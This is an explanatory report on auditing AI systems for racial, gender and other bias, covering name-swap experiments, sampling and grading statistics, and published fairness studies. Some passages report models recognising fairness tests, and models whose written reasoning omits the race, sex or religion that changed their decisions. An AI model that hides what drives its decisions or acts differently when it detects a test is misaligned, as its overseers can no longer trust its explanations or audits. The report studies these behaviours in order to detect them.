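Social scientists call this kind of study a correspondence experiment when it uses written applications from invented people. In the best-known example, from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago. According to Gao and colleagues, résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than résumés with Black-sounding names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points.

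Kline, Rose and Walters ran the largest such experiment in the United States, reported in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and found that a distinctively Black name reduced the chance of contact by an average of 2.1 percentage points. The gap had a standard deviation of 1.9 points between companies, so it would have been almost zero at a company one standard deviation below the average and about 4 points at a company one standard deviation above it.

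Men and women had similar chances on average, but the gap between them had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across companies, because some favoured men and others favoured women. The average is therefore a poor measure of bias at any one employer, and the same is true of language models.

### Résumé screening by language models

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) started with real applications from 801 people for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. When GPT-3.5 rated the applicants from 1 to 5, the racial group with the highest selection rate depended on the cut-off score. Those rates couldn't show whether the model was biased or the groups had different qualifications.

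The researchers therefore made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two sexes, by changing names, pronouns and titles. They gave these to eight models, which generally rated women somewhat higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates somewhat higher than white candidates. The version published in 2025, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, suggests that the cause may be post-training, a later stage of training that developers use partly to correct bias.

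VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) summarises an experiment in which An, Huang, Lin and Tai asked five models to score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. All five favoured women, but most penalised Black men. Compared with white men with the same qualifications, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. With equal numbers of men and women, the average scores of Black and white candidates differ by less than 0.1 points, so an auditor who tested race without sex could have missed the penalty for Black men.

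Gao and colleagues tested 14 models, and only GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white names. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, and four showed no clear gap. They also tested 12 of the newer models for differences between men and women, and ten favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. But only one of their models dates from 2023, and other researchers got different results from GPT-3.5.

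| GPT-3.5 in three studies | Gaebler and colleagues | An and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | Real, with altered names and other details | Invented résumés | Invented profiles |
| Output | Rating from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 | Yes or no |
| Women compared with men | Rated higher | Scored higher | Accepted less often |
| Black candidates compared with white candidates | Rated higher | Women scored higher, men lower | Accepted less often |

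The studies may have used different releases of GPT-3.5, but the model's age can't be the whole explanation. The task and the materials probably matter too.

A ranking experiment by Wilson and Caliskan is further evidence of bias against Black men. It used three models and 39,814 combinations of a job description and 80 equally qualified candidates, according to *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026). Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* reports that some systems discriminated significantly by sex and race, especially against Black men.

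A test of more recent models found very little bias. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, loans and emergency triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. The racial gap in job shortlisting was 0.2 percentage points, and the confidence interval ruled out gaps much above half a point. The rankings for loans and triage were less precise and could have missed gaps as large as those in earlier research.

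### Why the studies disagree

Names are an imperfect signal of race. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which supplied the applications for Vohra and Ravikiran's test, warns that names also suggest social class, and that Hispanic names may suggest immigration status. A model that penalises a name might be reacting to any of these. An auditor who uses only one name per group also can't tell whether the result is specific to that name.

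Different signals of the same group can produce different results. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on medical, salary and legal questions with 14.8 million prompts. The prompts signalled that a user was Black or white through a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement, and the study measured how each signal changed the answers compared with no signal.

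The way the researchers signalled a user's race affected the answers more than which race they signalled. Changes in the answers correlated at about 0.98 between Black and white users when the type of signal was the same, but at only about 0.66 between different types of signal for users of the same race. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, some signals suggested that it favoured Black users and others suggested the opposite.

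Realistic details can also bring out bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real résumés with altered names and told them not to discriminate. In a simple version of the task, the models showed little bias. But when the prompt included a real company's name, location and description of its culture, one open model's gap in favour of Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. When the prompt described Meta, three leading commercial models showed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

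Asking those models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The bias was about as large without the diversity language in Meta's description. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), Kitahara and Yamaguchi found that the wording of a job advert could trigger racial and gender bias in six models.

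Given these results, it is risky to assume that a model tested with a short, generic prompt will behave the same way with an employer's actual prompt. An auditor of a hiring tool should test it with the same instructions and company information that the employer uses.

The order in which candidates are listed can also affect their ranking. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings of four candidates, being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places. This was about twice the largest demographic effect, although the difference between the two could be due to chance. An auditor who always listed the white candidate first could easily mistake the effect of order for racial bias.

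Vohra and Ravikiran almost made a similar mistake. When they reworded the instructions, ratings of Black candidates appeared to fall by 0.32 points relative to those of white candidates, but the two groups' names had appeared on different applications. After they corrected for this, the effect nearly disappeared.

Models may also recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models one application under four names and later asked what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also ranked all four candidates equally every time. They gave the same tied rankings when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't necessarily mean that models behave better when they recognise a test. When the applications varied in quality, which made the comparison less obvious, the models identified it as a fairness test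 only 2% of the time.

The results of even a good test can go out of date. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested how models from several providers chose start-ups for investment, varying the founder's name and university. Of the four models in the September 2025 test, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. With identical prompts, its preference for founders from elite universities was about four-fifths as large as before, and its overall pattern of bias was significantly different. New York City accepts a hiring audit for up to a year, even if the provider changes the model.

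Choosing the model that scores best on a standard bias test may not help an employer avoid these problems. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten such tests on ten leading models and found that the tests detected bias but generally ranked the models differently.

### Identical patients

Tests with medical cases have also produced conflicting results. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study in which Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical details but different descriptions of the patient's background. The models produced more than 1.7 million answers.

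The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other groups. They also recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients. These patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after correction for multiple testing.

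To test medical advice with matched inputs, an auditor has to judge which details should matter. A doctor might reasonably treat a homeless patient differently because the patient has nowhere to recover, and a patient's sex can change the likely causes of abdominal pain. Omar and colleagues found no support in clinical reasoning or guidelines for the differences they measured, but an auditor has to argue separately for each attribute that it shouldn't affect the advice. In hiring, an auditor can usually assume more safely that race and sex are irrelevant.

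American doctors have often given Black patients less pain medication than white patients, and Young and Matthews looked for bias in models' decisions about treating pain. Their larger experiment tested 17 models, some at more than one setting, on six cases they had written and 50 written by clinicians. None of its 1,386 comparisons between patients of different races or sexes was significant after correction. Average pain ratings differed by less than one point on a scale from 0 to 10.

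The evidence on opioid decisions was weaker. A smaller experiment with four models found no significant difference, but it couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points, so it isn't strong evidence of equal treatment. But the share of answers giving the same white male patients the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the model and its settings.

Omar and colleagues measured other kinds of recommendation and included attributes such as income and housing, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. A hospital can't assume a model that rates pain equally across patient groups will also recommend scans or mental health assessments equally.

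### Summaries of care records

Matched inputs can also reveal bias in text that nobody would think to complain about. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took the records of 617 older people from a London council and made a male and a female version of each. Rickman then asked models to summarise both versions and compared the summaries' sentiment, word choice and themes.

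Meta's Llama 3 showed no differences between men and women on any measure. Google's Gemma showed the largest differences of the four models tested, including two from 2019. Its summaries for men focused more on physical and mental health problems and used more direct language, while those for women more often played down their needs. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* describes how Gemma stated cognitive decline and the risk of fractures plainly in a man's summary, but recast the same facts as emotional sensitivity and anxiety in a woman's.

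Social workers could use such summaries to decide how much help someone needs. Rickman's results show bias in the summaries, but not how often it would change the care someone received.

### Biases missing from a model's explanation

The reasoning a language model writes out before its answer may not reveal bias in individual decisions. Karvonen and Marks tested this with Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it accepted Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often than white and male candidates. They examined its reasoning for 63 résumés on which its decision depended on the candidate's apparent race or sex, and found no acknowledgment that either was a factor.

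In one pair, the model accepted Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé. In its explanations, it treated a military background and an unpolished résumé as minor concerns for Williams but as reasons to reject Baker. Either explanation would probably seem reasonable on its own.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, developed a way to search for such hidden biases automatically:

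- A language model reads 30 applications and suggests details that might influence decisions.
- Another model writes two versions of many applications, one that emphasises the detail and one that removes or reverses it.
- The model under test decides on both versions and explains its reasoning.
- The researchers report a hidden bias if the detail has a significant effect on decisions and the model cites it in no more than 30% of the pairs where its decision changes.

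One study tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, five models had hidden biases in favour of women and five in favour of Black candidates, with gaps of about 3 to 5 percentage points. All the hidden racial and gender biases found across the three tasks favoured women or minorities.

The search also found biases that a standard audit of race and sex might miss. Three models approved more loans for applicants who seemed proficient in English, and two of these also favoured a formal writing style. Neither is a protected attribute, but a lender that favours fluent English speakers could put some immigrant groups at a disadvantage.

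In one loan application, a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model described the applicant's debts as too high in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other, without mentioning religion in either. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

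Arcuschin and colleagues checked their method by secretly instructing a model to be biased, and the method detected 85% of these biases. It can still miss any bias that nobody suggests testing, and some changes to an application may alter more than the intended detail. The researchers count any systematic effect on decisions as bias, so someone still has to judge whether each effect is unfair.

Checking explanations for mentions of race or sex isn't a reliable alternative to testing with matched inputs. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned such details much more often than the other models, sometimes only to dismiss them as irrelevant. Of 30 hidden biases found in other models, 17 had no significant effect on Grok's decisions. Flagging every explanation that mentions race could therefore flag decisions that race didn't affect and miss some that it did.

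### Job adverts on Facebook

Outsiders can sometimes test a deployed system without access to its code or records. The campaign group Global Witness placed real job adverts on Facebook without targeting men or women, and let Facebook's system choose who saw them.

| Job | Share of the advert's audience |
|---|---|
| Mechanic | 96% men |
| Pilot | 75% men |
| Psychologist | 77% women |
| Nursery nurse | 95% women |

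This experiment changed the job, whereas a name-swap test changes the person. Facebook showed one advert almost entirely to men and another almost entirely to women, so the overall mix of men and women on the platform can't explain the results. The results don't show whether the system used people's sex directly or used related information, such as the adverts they had clicked on before.

A woman who never sees an advert for a mechanic's job can't complain about missing it. Global Witness could still measure who saw such adverts, because advertisers receive totals for the people who see them.

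The group ran similar experiments in six countries, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. The group and the Dutch organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann then challenged Meta, Facebook's owner, by asking the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether the company had indirectly discriminated (MediaLaws, *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*). Indirect discrimination is the European counterpart of disparate impact and doesn't require proof of intent.

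The Institute ruled against Meta on 18 February 2025. Dotto (2025), in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, reports that the Institute found that the system reinforced stereotypes and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted it. KVIA adds that Meta had failed to show that its system didn't discriminate. Global Witness had seen the results of only a few adverts, whereas Meta had data on all of them, so it made sense to expect Meta to explain the clear pattern found by the outside test.

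A French regulator later ruled that the system broke anti-discrimination law and ordered changes, according to CNN. Meta disagreed with that decision.

### From test cases to real users

The main weakness of most matched-input tests is that researchers invent or select the cases. The tests can show that a system is biased in those cases, but not how often the bias affects real users.

Suppose a hiring model treats both versions of a clearly strong or clearly weak application alike, but accepts 60% of borderline applications from one group and 40% from the other. If half of the test cases are borderline, the test will show a gap of 10 percentage points. If only 5% of real applicants are borderline, the same bias will create a gap of 1 point in actual hiring decisions.

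An and colleagues estimate that the biases they found could affect about 150,000 Black men in the United States, even if employers used AI only for entry-level jobs. Their experiment with 361,000 invented résumés is good evidence of a bias, but the estimate is only as reliable as two assumptions: that employers use a cut-off score of 80 out of 100, and that the model treats real applicants as it treated the invented ones.

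A matched-input test can also miss disparities that affect many people. The pymetrics models did not receive names, so swapping names would have changed nothing, even though the company's records showed adverse impact. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from their applications for teaching jobs, the differences in selection rates hardly changed, and the models could still often infer applicants' race and sex.

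Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni group. Models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges over those from mostly white colleges. Most of this gap disappeared when the researchers suppressed the models' internal representation of race, which suggests that the models had inferred race from the college. An auditor who changed only the names would have missed this bias.

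For these reasons, a matched-input test works best alongside a complete decision log. The log shows how large a disparity is among real applicants, and the test helps show whether the signal of race or sex itself contributes to it. An operator can also change the names in a random sample of real cases from the log, and researchers have extended this approach to real chatbot conversations.

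## How should unflagged outputs be sampled and graded?

A computer can easily calculate selection rates from a complete log, but someone has to read each case to find out whether a decision was wrong or a summary left out a symptom. Nobody can read 100,000 files, so the auditor draws a sample for readers to grade. The result depends on how the auditor draws the sample and how reliably the readers judge each case.

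### Three ways to draw a sample

In a simple random sample, every decision has the same chance of selection. The main drawback is that the sample includes few cases from small groups. Suppose 90% of a system's decisions are about one group, with a 2% error rate, and 10% are about another, with a 6% error rate. A random sample of 2,000 would include only about 200 decisions about the smaller group. The 95% confidence interval for the four-point gap in error rates would run from about 0.6 to 7.4 points.

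A stratified sample takes a fixed number of decisions from each group. With 1,000 from each, the interval narrows to between 2.3 and 5.7 points. To get the overall error rate, the auditor has to weight each group's error rate by the group's share of all decisions, which gives 2.4% here, compared with 4% from a simple average of 2% and 6%. If the log doesn't record race, the auditor can stratify by the probability of each race, estimated from names and addresses.

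In a two-phase design, reviewers check every flagged decision and a random sample of the rest. Suppose 500 of 100,000 decisions were flagged, and reviewers find that 300 of those were wrong. They also check a random 2,000 of the other 99,500 and find 60 wrong, or 3%.

estimated wrong decisions = 300 + 99,500 × (60 / 2,000) = 3,285

The review of flagged decisions found 300 of these errors, or 9%. Allowing for sampling error, the total number of errors is probably between 2,540 and 4,030, so the review found between 7% and 12% of them.

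The weighting is essential because each unflagged decision in the sample represents about 50 others. An auditor who divided the 360 errors by the 2,500 cases checked would report an error rate of 14.4% instead of 3.3%.

A simple random sample of 2,500 would have estimated the total slightly more precisely, since so few of the errors are among the flagged decisions. But the operator has to answer complaints anyway, and the two-phase design also shows what they miss. This is most useful when the auditor separates the results by group, as in this breakdown of the same 100,000 decisions:

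| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Flagged | 250 | 250 |
| Flagged and wrong | 200 | 100 |
| Unflagged decisions sampled | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong in the sample | 20 | 40 |
| Estimated wrong decisions | 1,195 | 2,090 |
| Share found by the flagged review | 17% | 5% |

The system wrongs the second group about 1.75 times as often as the first, although the flagged cases alone suggest that it wrongs the first group twice as often. The last row estimates the share of errors that are flagged in each group. An administrator has to assume these shares when using the test for over-represented groups that Dai and colleagues proposed. An operator could estimate them from a sample, then use complaints as an early warning until reporting habits change.

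### How many cases an auditor needs

To compare two rates, an auditor needs roughly this many cases from each group:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the rates the auditor wants to tell apart. For a test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. For the résumé screen's 50% and 46%:

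n = 2.8² × (0.25 + 0.2484) / 0.04² ≈ 2,440

| Rates to tell apart | Cases needed from each group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 46% | 2,440 |
| 50% and 48% | 9,790 |
| 6% and 3% | 745 |
| 4% and 3% | 5,290 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many cases. A complete log often contains enough cases to compare selection rates, as the résumé screen's does. The number of cases matters more when measuring error rates, because people have to read each one.

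Small groups require even larger samples. If a group accounts for 5% of decisions, a simple random sample needs about 48,800 cases to include 2,440 from that group. If a group defined by race, sex and age together accounts for 1%, the sample needs about 244,000. Stratifying avoids the need for such large samples, but only if the system has made enough decisions about the group. If it made fewer than about 1,220 decisions about the group selected at 46%, no number of cases from the other group would give 80% power.

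Intersections also require more comparisons. Four racial groups and two sexes make eight groups, so an auditor who compares each with the same reference group runs seven tests. The auditor can limit false alarms by dividing the 5% significance level by seven. Each group then needs about 3,880 cases, or about 31,000 in total, compared with a total of 4,880 for a single comparison of two groups.

Auditors who test a language model from outside can share this work. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes that each auditor query the model with its own cases and send the others only summary statistics. Auditors can also reduce the number of queries by choosing each one based on earlier results. In *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), this method needed substantially fewer queries than passive sampling to measure disparities in a hate speech detector that the researchers had deliberately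 made severely biased. The reduction may differ for subtler bias. Cases chosen this way also don't represent a system's actual decisions unless the auditor corrects for how they were chosen.

### When the sample contains no harm

If reviewers check 2,000 random decisions and find no harm, the true rate of harm could still plausibly be as high as 3/2,000, or 0.15%. This bound comes from what statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance that n random cases include no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

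If an auditor finds no harm in 2,000 cases, the upper limit of 3/n is 0.15%, so 100,000 decisions could still include up to 150 harmful ones. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000, the auditor would need 300,000 cases without harm. Both calculations assume that reviewers recognise every harm they see. If they recognise only 80%, the limit rises to 3.75/n.

Random sampling therefore cannot replace investigating individual reports of rare disasters. An operator can also sample more heavily where disasters are more likely, such as among medical summaries that mention a dose, and then give those cases less weight when estimating the overall rate.

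### Checking a system continuously

A single sample covers one period, but developers update models and the mix of applicants changes. If an auditor runs an ordinary test on a fair system every week, using new data each time and a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 93%.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, developed a test that avoids this problem. Like the later test for complaints, it tracks the money of an imaginary gambler, but here the gambler bets on the decisions themselves. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and considers one decision from each group at a time:

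new money = old money × [1 + λ(Y₁ − Y₂)]

Y₁ is 1 if the person from the first group gets the favourable decision and 0 otherwise, and Y₂ is the same for the second group. λ is the share of the money that the gambler bets on the first group doing better. A negative λ means a bet on the second group. The gambler has to choose λ before seeing each pair.

If λ is 0.08, the money grows by 8% when only the first person succeeds, shrinks by 8% when only the second does, and otherwise stays the same. If both groups have the same success rate, the gambler gains nothing on average, and the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can therefore check the total after every pair and report bias as soon as it reaches 20.

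With rates of 50% and 46%, the best fixed bet is 8% on the first group, which would need about 1,900 pairs on average. A real auditor doesn't know the best bet in advance, so the method adjusts λ based on earlier results, which takes more pairs.

Chugg and colleagues compared their betting test with ordinary permutation tests on credit, census and health insurance data. Repeating the permutation test without correction sometimes detected bias sooner, but its false alarm rate was above 50%. Tightening the threshold for detecting bias with each new batch of data controlled the false alarms, but the corrected test usually took longer than the betting test to detect bias. When the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps in one experiment, the betting test still kept false alarms within its limit, while the corrected permutation test sometimes exceeded it.

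An auditor can also set a tolerance so that the method ignores gaps too small to matter. Detection time depends roughly on the inverse square of the difference between the true gap and the tolerance, so a four-point gap takes about four times as long to detect with a two-point tolerance as with none. An auditor can also use the test on a stratified sample by weighting each case, although very uneven sampling slows detection. The test might miss a gap that opens briefly and then closes.

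An outside auditor who pays for each query can use the same approach to stop early. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), the auditor queries a classifier one case at a time until the evidence is strong enough to decide whether the disparity is within a set tolerance. If the classifier provides scores, the auditor can use them, but the test then only approximately measures disparity in the classifier's yes-or-no decisions.

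### Grading without knowing the group

Graders can introduce their own bias. To limit this, an auditor can remove names and pronouns, mix flagged and unflagged cases, and write down what counts as a defect before grading starts. Two experts should grade some of the same cases independently. If they often disagree, the definition of a defect probably needs revising.

Model graders need the same precautions. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to look for harmful stereotypes in pairs of chatbot answers. When they told it which group had received each answer, it called nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, and it often contradicted itself by giving the same verdict after they swapped the groups. They reduced the problem by hiding the groups and asking the model which answer would stereotypically go to which group.

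Blinding is never complete. A grader may infer someone's race from their dialect or college, and in medicine the grader may need to know the patient's sex to judge whether the advice was correct.

### How grader errors distort rare rates

Reading thousands of outputs is expensive, so companies increasingly use model graders. A grader's sensitivity is the share of defective outputs that it marks as defective, and its specificity is the share of sound outputs that it passes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains how these affect the results. Applied to defects:

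marked rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives an estimate of the true rate:

true rate = (marked rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity marks 3% of outputs as defective. The true rate is 0.01/0.78, or about 1.3%. For 10,000 outputs, the numbers are:

| | Defective | Sound | Total |
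|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as defective | 103 | 197 | 300 |
| Passed | 25 | 9,675 | 9,700 |
| Total | 128 | 9,872 | 10,000 |

The grader judges about 98% of outputs correctly, but about two-thirds of the outputs it marks as defective are sound. When defects are rare, even a small error rate on sound outputs can produce more false marks than there are real defects.

The corrected rate is also very sensitive to the specificity. A specificity of 97% would give a corrected rate of zero, and 99% would give 2.5%. An auditor who estimated the specificity from 1,000 sound outputs would know it only to within about 0.9 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.4%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to narrow it by choosing which outputs people label.

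### Correcting a grader with human labels

Prediction-powered inference combines a grader's results for many outputs with human labels for a random subsample. Fiedler describes a version called PPI++:

estimate = human rate in subsample + λ × (grader's rate overall − grader's rate in subsample)

λ controls how much the grader's results affect the estimate. Suppose the grader marks 3.0% of all outputs as defective. People label a random 2,000 and find defects in 1.3%, while the grader marks 3.1% of the same 2,000. Because the grader's rate is slightly higher in the sample than overall, the sample probably has a slightly higher share of defects than the full set. With λ at 0.34, the estimate is 1.3% − 0.34 × (3.1% − 3.0%), or about 1.27%.

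That λ is about the best value for a grader with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity. If the grader also checks a much larger set of outputs, the 2,000 human labels become about as informative as 2,700 would be without the grader. With λ at 1, the estimate would be less precise than one from the human labels alone, because the grader's false marks would add more noise than information.

The two-phase design can be more efficient for rare defects. In the example of 10,000 outputs, people could label all 300 that the grader marked and a random 1,700 of those it passed. The margin of error would be about half that of 2,000 labels chosen entirely at random. The labels from the passed outputs are still necessary, since nothing else would reveal the 25 defects the grader missed.

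### When a grader makes more mistakes about one group

A grader whose error rates are the same for every group distorts the size of a real disparity. If its error rates differ between groups, it can also make a disparity appear where none exists. Suppose 1% of outputs are defective in each of two groups, and the grader's sensitivity is 80% for both. Its specificity is 98% for the first group's outputs but 95% for the second's, perhaps because it misreads the second group's dialect.

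| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of defects | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Rate marked by the grader | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Rate corrected with the first group's error rates | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Rate corrected with each group's own error rates | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The grader makes the second group's outputs look about twice as bad as the first's. If the auditor measures the grader's errors only on the first group and uses them to correct both groups' scores, the second group's outputs look almost five times as bad as the first's. The auditor should therefore collect human labels separately for each group.

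Fiedler found that this kind of mistake matters in practice, though the study compared models rather than groups of people. Two graders judged two models' answers to biology questions. Fiedler measured each grader's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is zero for a grader no better than chance. One grader scored 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. Correcting the models' scores with the same error rates for both produced a confident result in the wrong direction.

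Several studies show that graders' errors depend on how a text is written. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had four models label each of 3,822 passages as favouring one of two people or neither. They then added typos or slang, or removed punctuation, without changing the meaning, and had the models label the passages again. The models were far more likely to relabel a neutral passage as biased than a biased one as neutral, by as much as 120 to 1.

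With moderate noise in the passages, GPT-5.4 changed about 2% of its verdicts as a grader, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B changed up to 12%. Adding expressions from Singaporean, Indian and West African English had a similar effect to adding social media slang. A model wrote the passages and the researchers added the errors, so real writing could give different results. But a grader that reads whole conversations might well report more bias in conversations with people who write informally.

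*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models, which score possible answers while developers train a chatbot. The test used 1,843 prompts in mainstream English and in an automatic translation into African American Language. The models agreed with the preferred answer less often in the translated version, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. When a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, the reward model preferred a refusal in the mainstream version but an answer that revealed the PIN in the translated one.

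All 17 also gave higher scores to mainstream English in the automatically translated pairs. But when people had written the African American Language text, six gave clearly higher scores to mainstream English and nine to African American Language, so awkward translation may explain part of the first result.

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that model graders also judged the same content inconsistently across languages and did especially badly in languages with little training data. An auditor who has checked a grader only in English shouldn't use it to compare English speakers with other users.

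### OpenAI's 2024 study of names in real conversations

Eloundou and colleagues carried out the first large-scale fairness evaluation based on real chat data. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it tested older models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview. In this matched-input test, the researchers took the first messages from real ChatGPT conversations and generated new answers to each message as if users with different names had sent it.

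The researchers collected 1.1 million English prompts from paying users, sent between late 2023 and January 2024. GPT-4o sorted them into 66 tasks, such as writing a story or debugging code. The tasks covered only about 30% of all prompts, so the researchers also kept a random sample of 100,000 prompts of any kind.

The chatbot could give different answers even when the name stayed the same. By chance, it might advise a woman to become a nurse and a man to become a doctor, but the reverse would be equally likely. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of ordinary ones. Opposite biases could cancel out in this net figure, but reversed stereotypes were only about a tenth as common as ordinary ones.

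To protect privacy, the researchers removed personal information and had GPT-4o analyse the conversations, so that people rarely needed to read them. They published only totals and generic descriptions. The human raters who checked GPT-4o's judgements saw only answers to prompts from two public collections of chats. The raters assessed 50 pairs of answers for the gender check, and the researchers ran similar checks for race.

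| Groups compared | Correlation between GPT-4o and human ratings | Agreement on the direction of the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and white | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and white | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and white | 0.34 | 42% |

The researchers wrote that graders from other companies didn't agree substantially better with people, but in their figures the largest Llama 3.1 model reached a correlation of 0.69 for the Hispanic comparison, twice GPT-4o's. Using several graders could have made that result more reliable.

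In random conversations, fewer than 0.1% of pairs showed a harmful gender stereotype after this subtraction. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks, exceeding 2% when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. Ratings for harmful racial stereotypes were generally lower, but the grader was also less reliable on race. The researchers found no significant difference in answer quality between groups.

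They found that gender bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller in models after reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, than before it. They also found that the rate depended on how the chatbot learned the user's name. For GPT-4o mini, it was about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory feature as when it came from the user's written instructions.

ChatGPT had access to the user's name in only about 15% of conversations. The study also couldn't detect bias caused by a user's writing style or choice of topic, because both versions of each prompt had the same wording. ChatGPT could therefore show a low rate of name bias and still give worse answers to people who write in a dialect.

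### A newer test with harder prompts

OpenAI still uses a version of this test. Its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 describes more than 600 prompts that OpenAI chose because an earlier model, GPT-4o mini, often gave biased answers to them. The user gives a male or female name, then asks for something such as a fairy tale. GPT-4o grades the answers for harmful gender stereotypes.

OpenAI estimates that these prompts are about ten times as difficult as normal traffic, so it divides the result by ten. But the prompts count as difficult because of how GPT-4o mini answered them. A newer model may have different weaknesses, so its bias in normal use could be more or less than a tenth of its bias on the test. The grader also dates from 2024, and its error rates may have changed along with the style of the answers. OpenAI could check both the factor of ten and the grader's error rates by running the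 new model on a random sample of recent conversations and having people label some of the results.

### Political bias in live traffic

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) includes an estimate from real use. The company also wrote about 500 test questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. The GPT-5 thinking model graded the answers for five problems, such as presenting political opinions as its own or covering only one side. The models showed little bias on neutral questions and moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, especially liberal ones.

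OpenAI then applied the same method to a sample of production traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. It published no sample size, confidence interval or grader error rate for that estimate. By the rule of three, OpenAI would have needed to grade about 30,000 responses and find no bias in any of them to support an upper limit of 0.01%. If it found any bias, it would have needed more.

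The low figure shows that the grader wrongly marked very few responses as biased, since false marks would have raised it. But it doesn't measure how much bias the grader missed. If the grader caught half of the biased responses, the true rate could be twice as high. The figure also depends on the threshold for counting a response as biased, because the grader scores bias from 0 to 1, and even OpenAI's own model answers didn't score zero.

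OpenAI acknowledges that the rate is low partly because people rarely ask politically slanted questions. If one response in 200 concerned politics, a rate of 0.01% across all responses would mean that 2% of the political ones were biased. The estimate also counts slanted answers without comparing how ChatGPT treats different groups of users, so it can't reveal a disparity between them.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses test prompts instead of live traffic to compare how evenly six models treat opposing viewpoints. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), two Claude models scored 95%, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97% and Grok 4 at 96%. GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic discussed its measurement of political bias again in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), published before the US midterms.

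### Should companies grade themselves?

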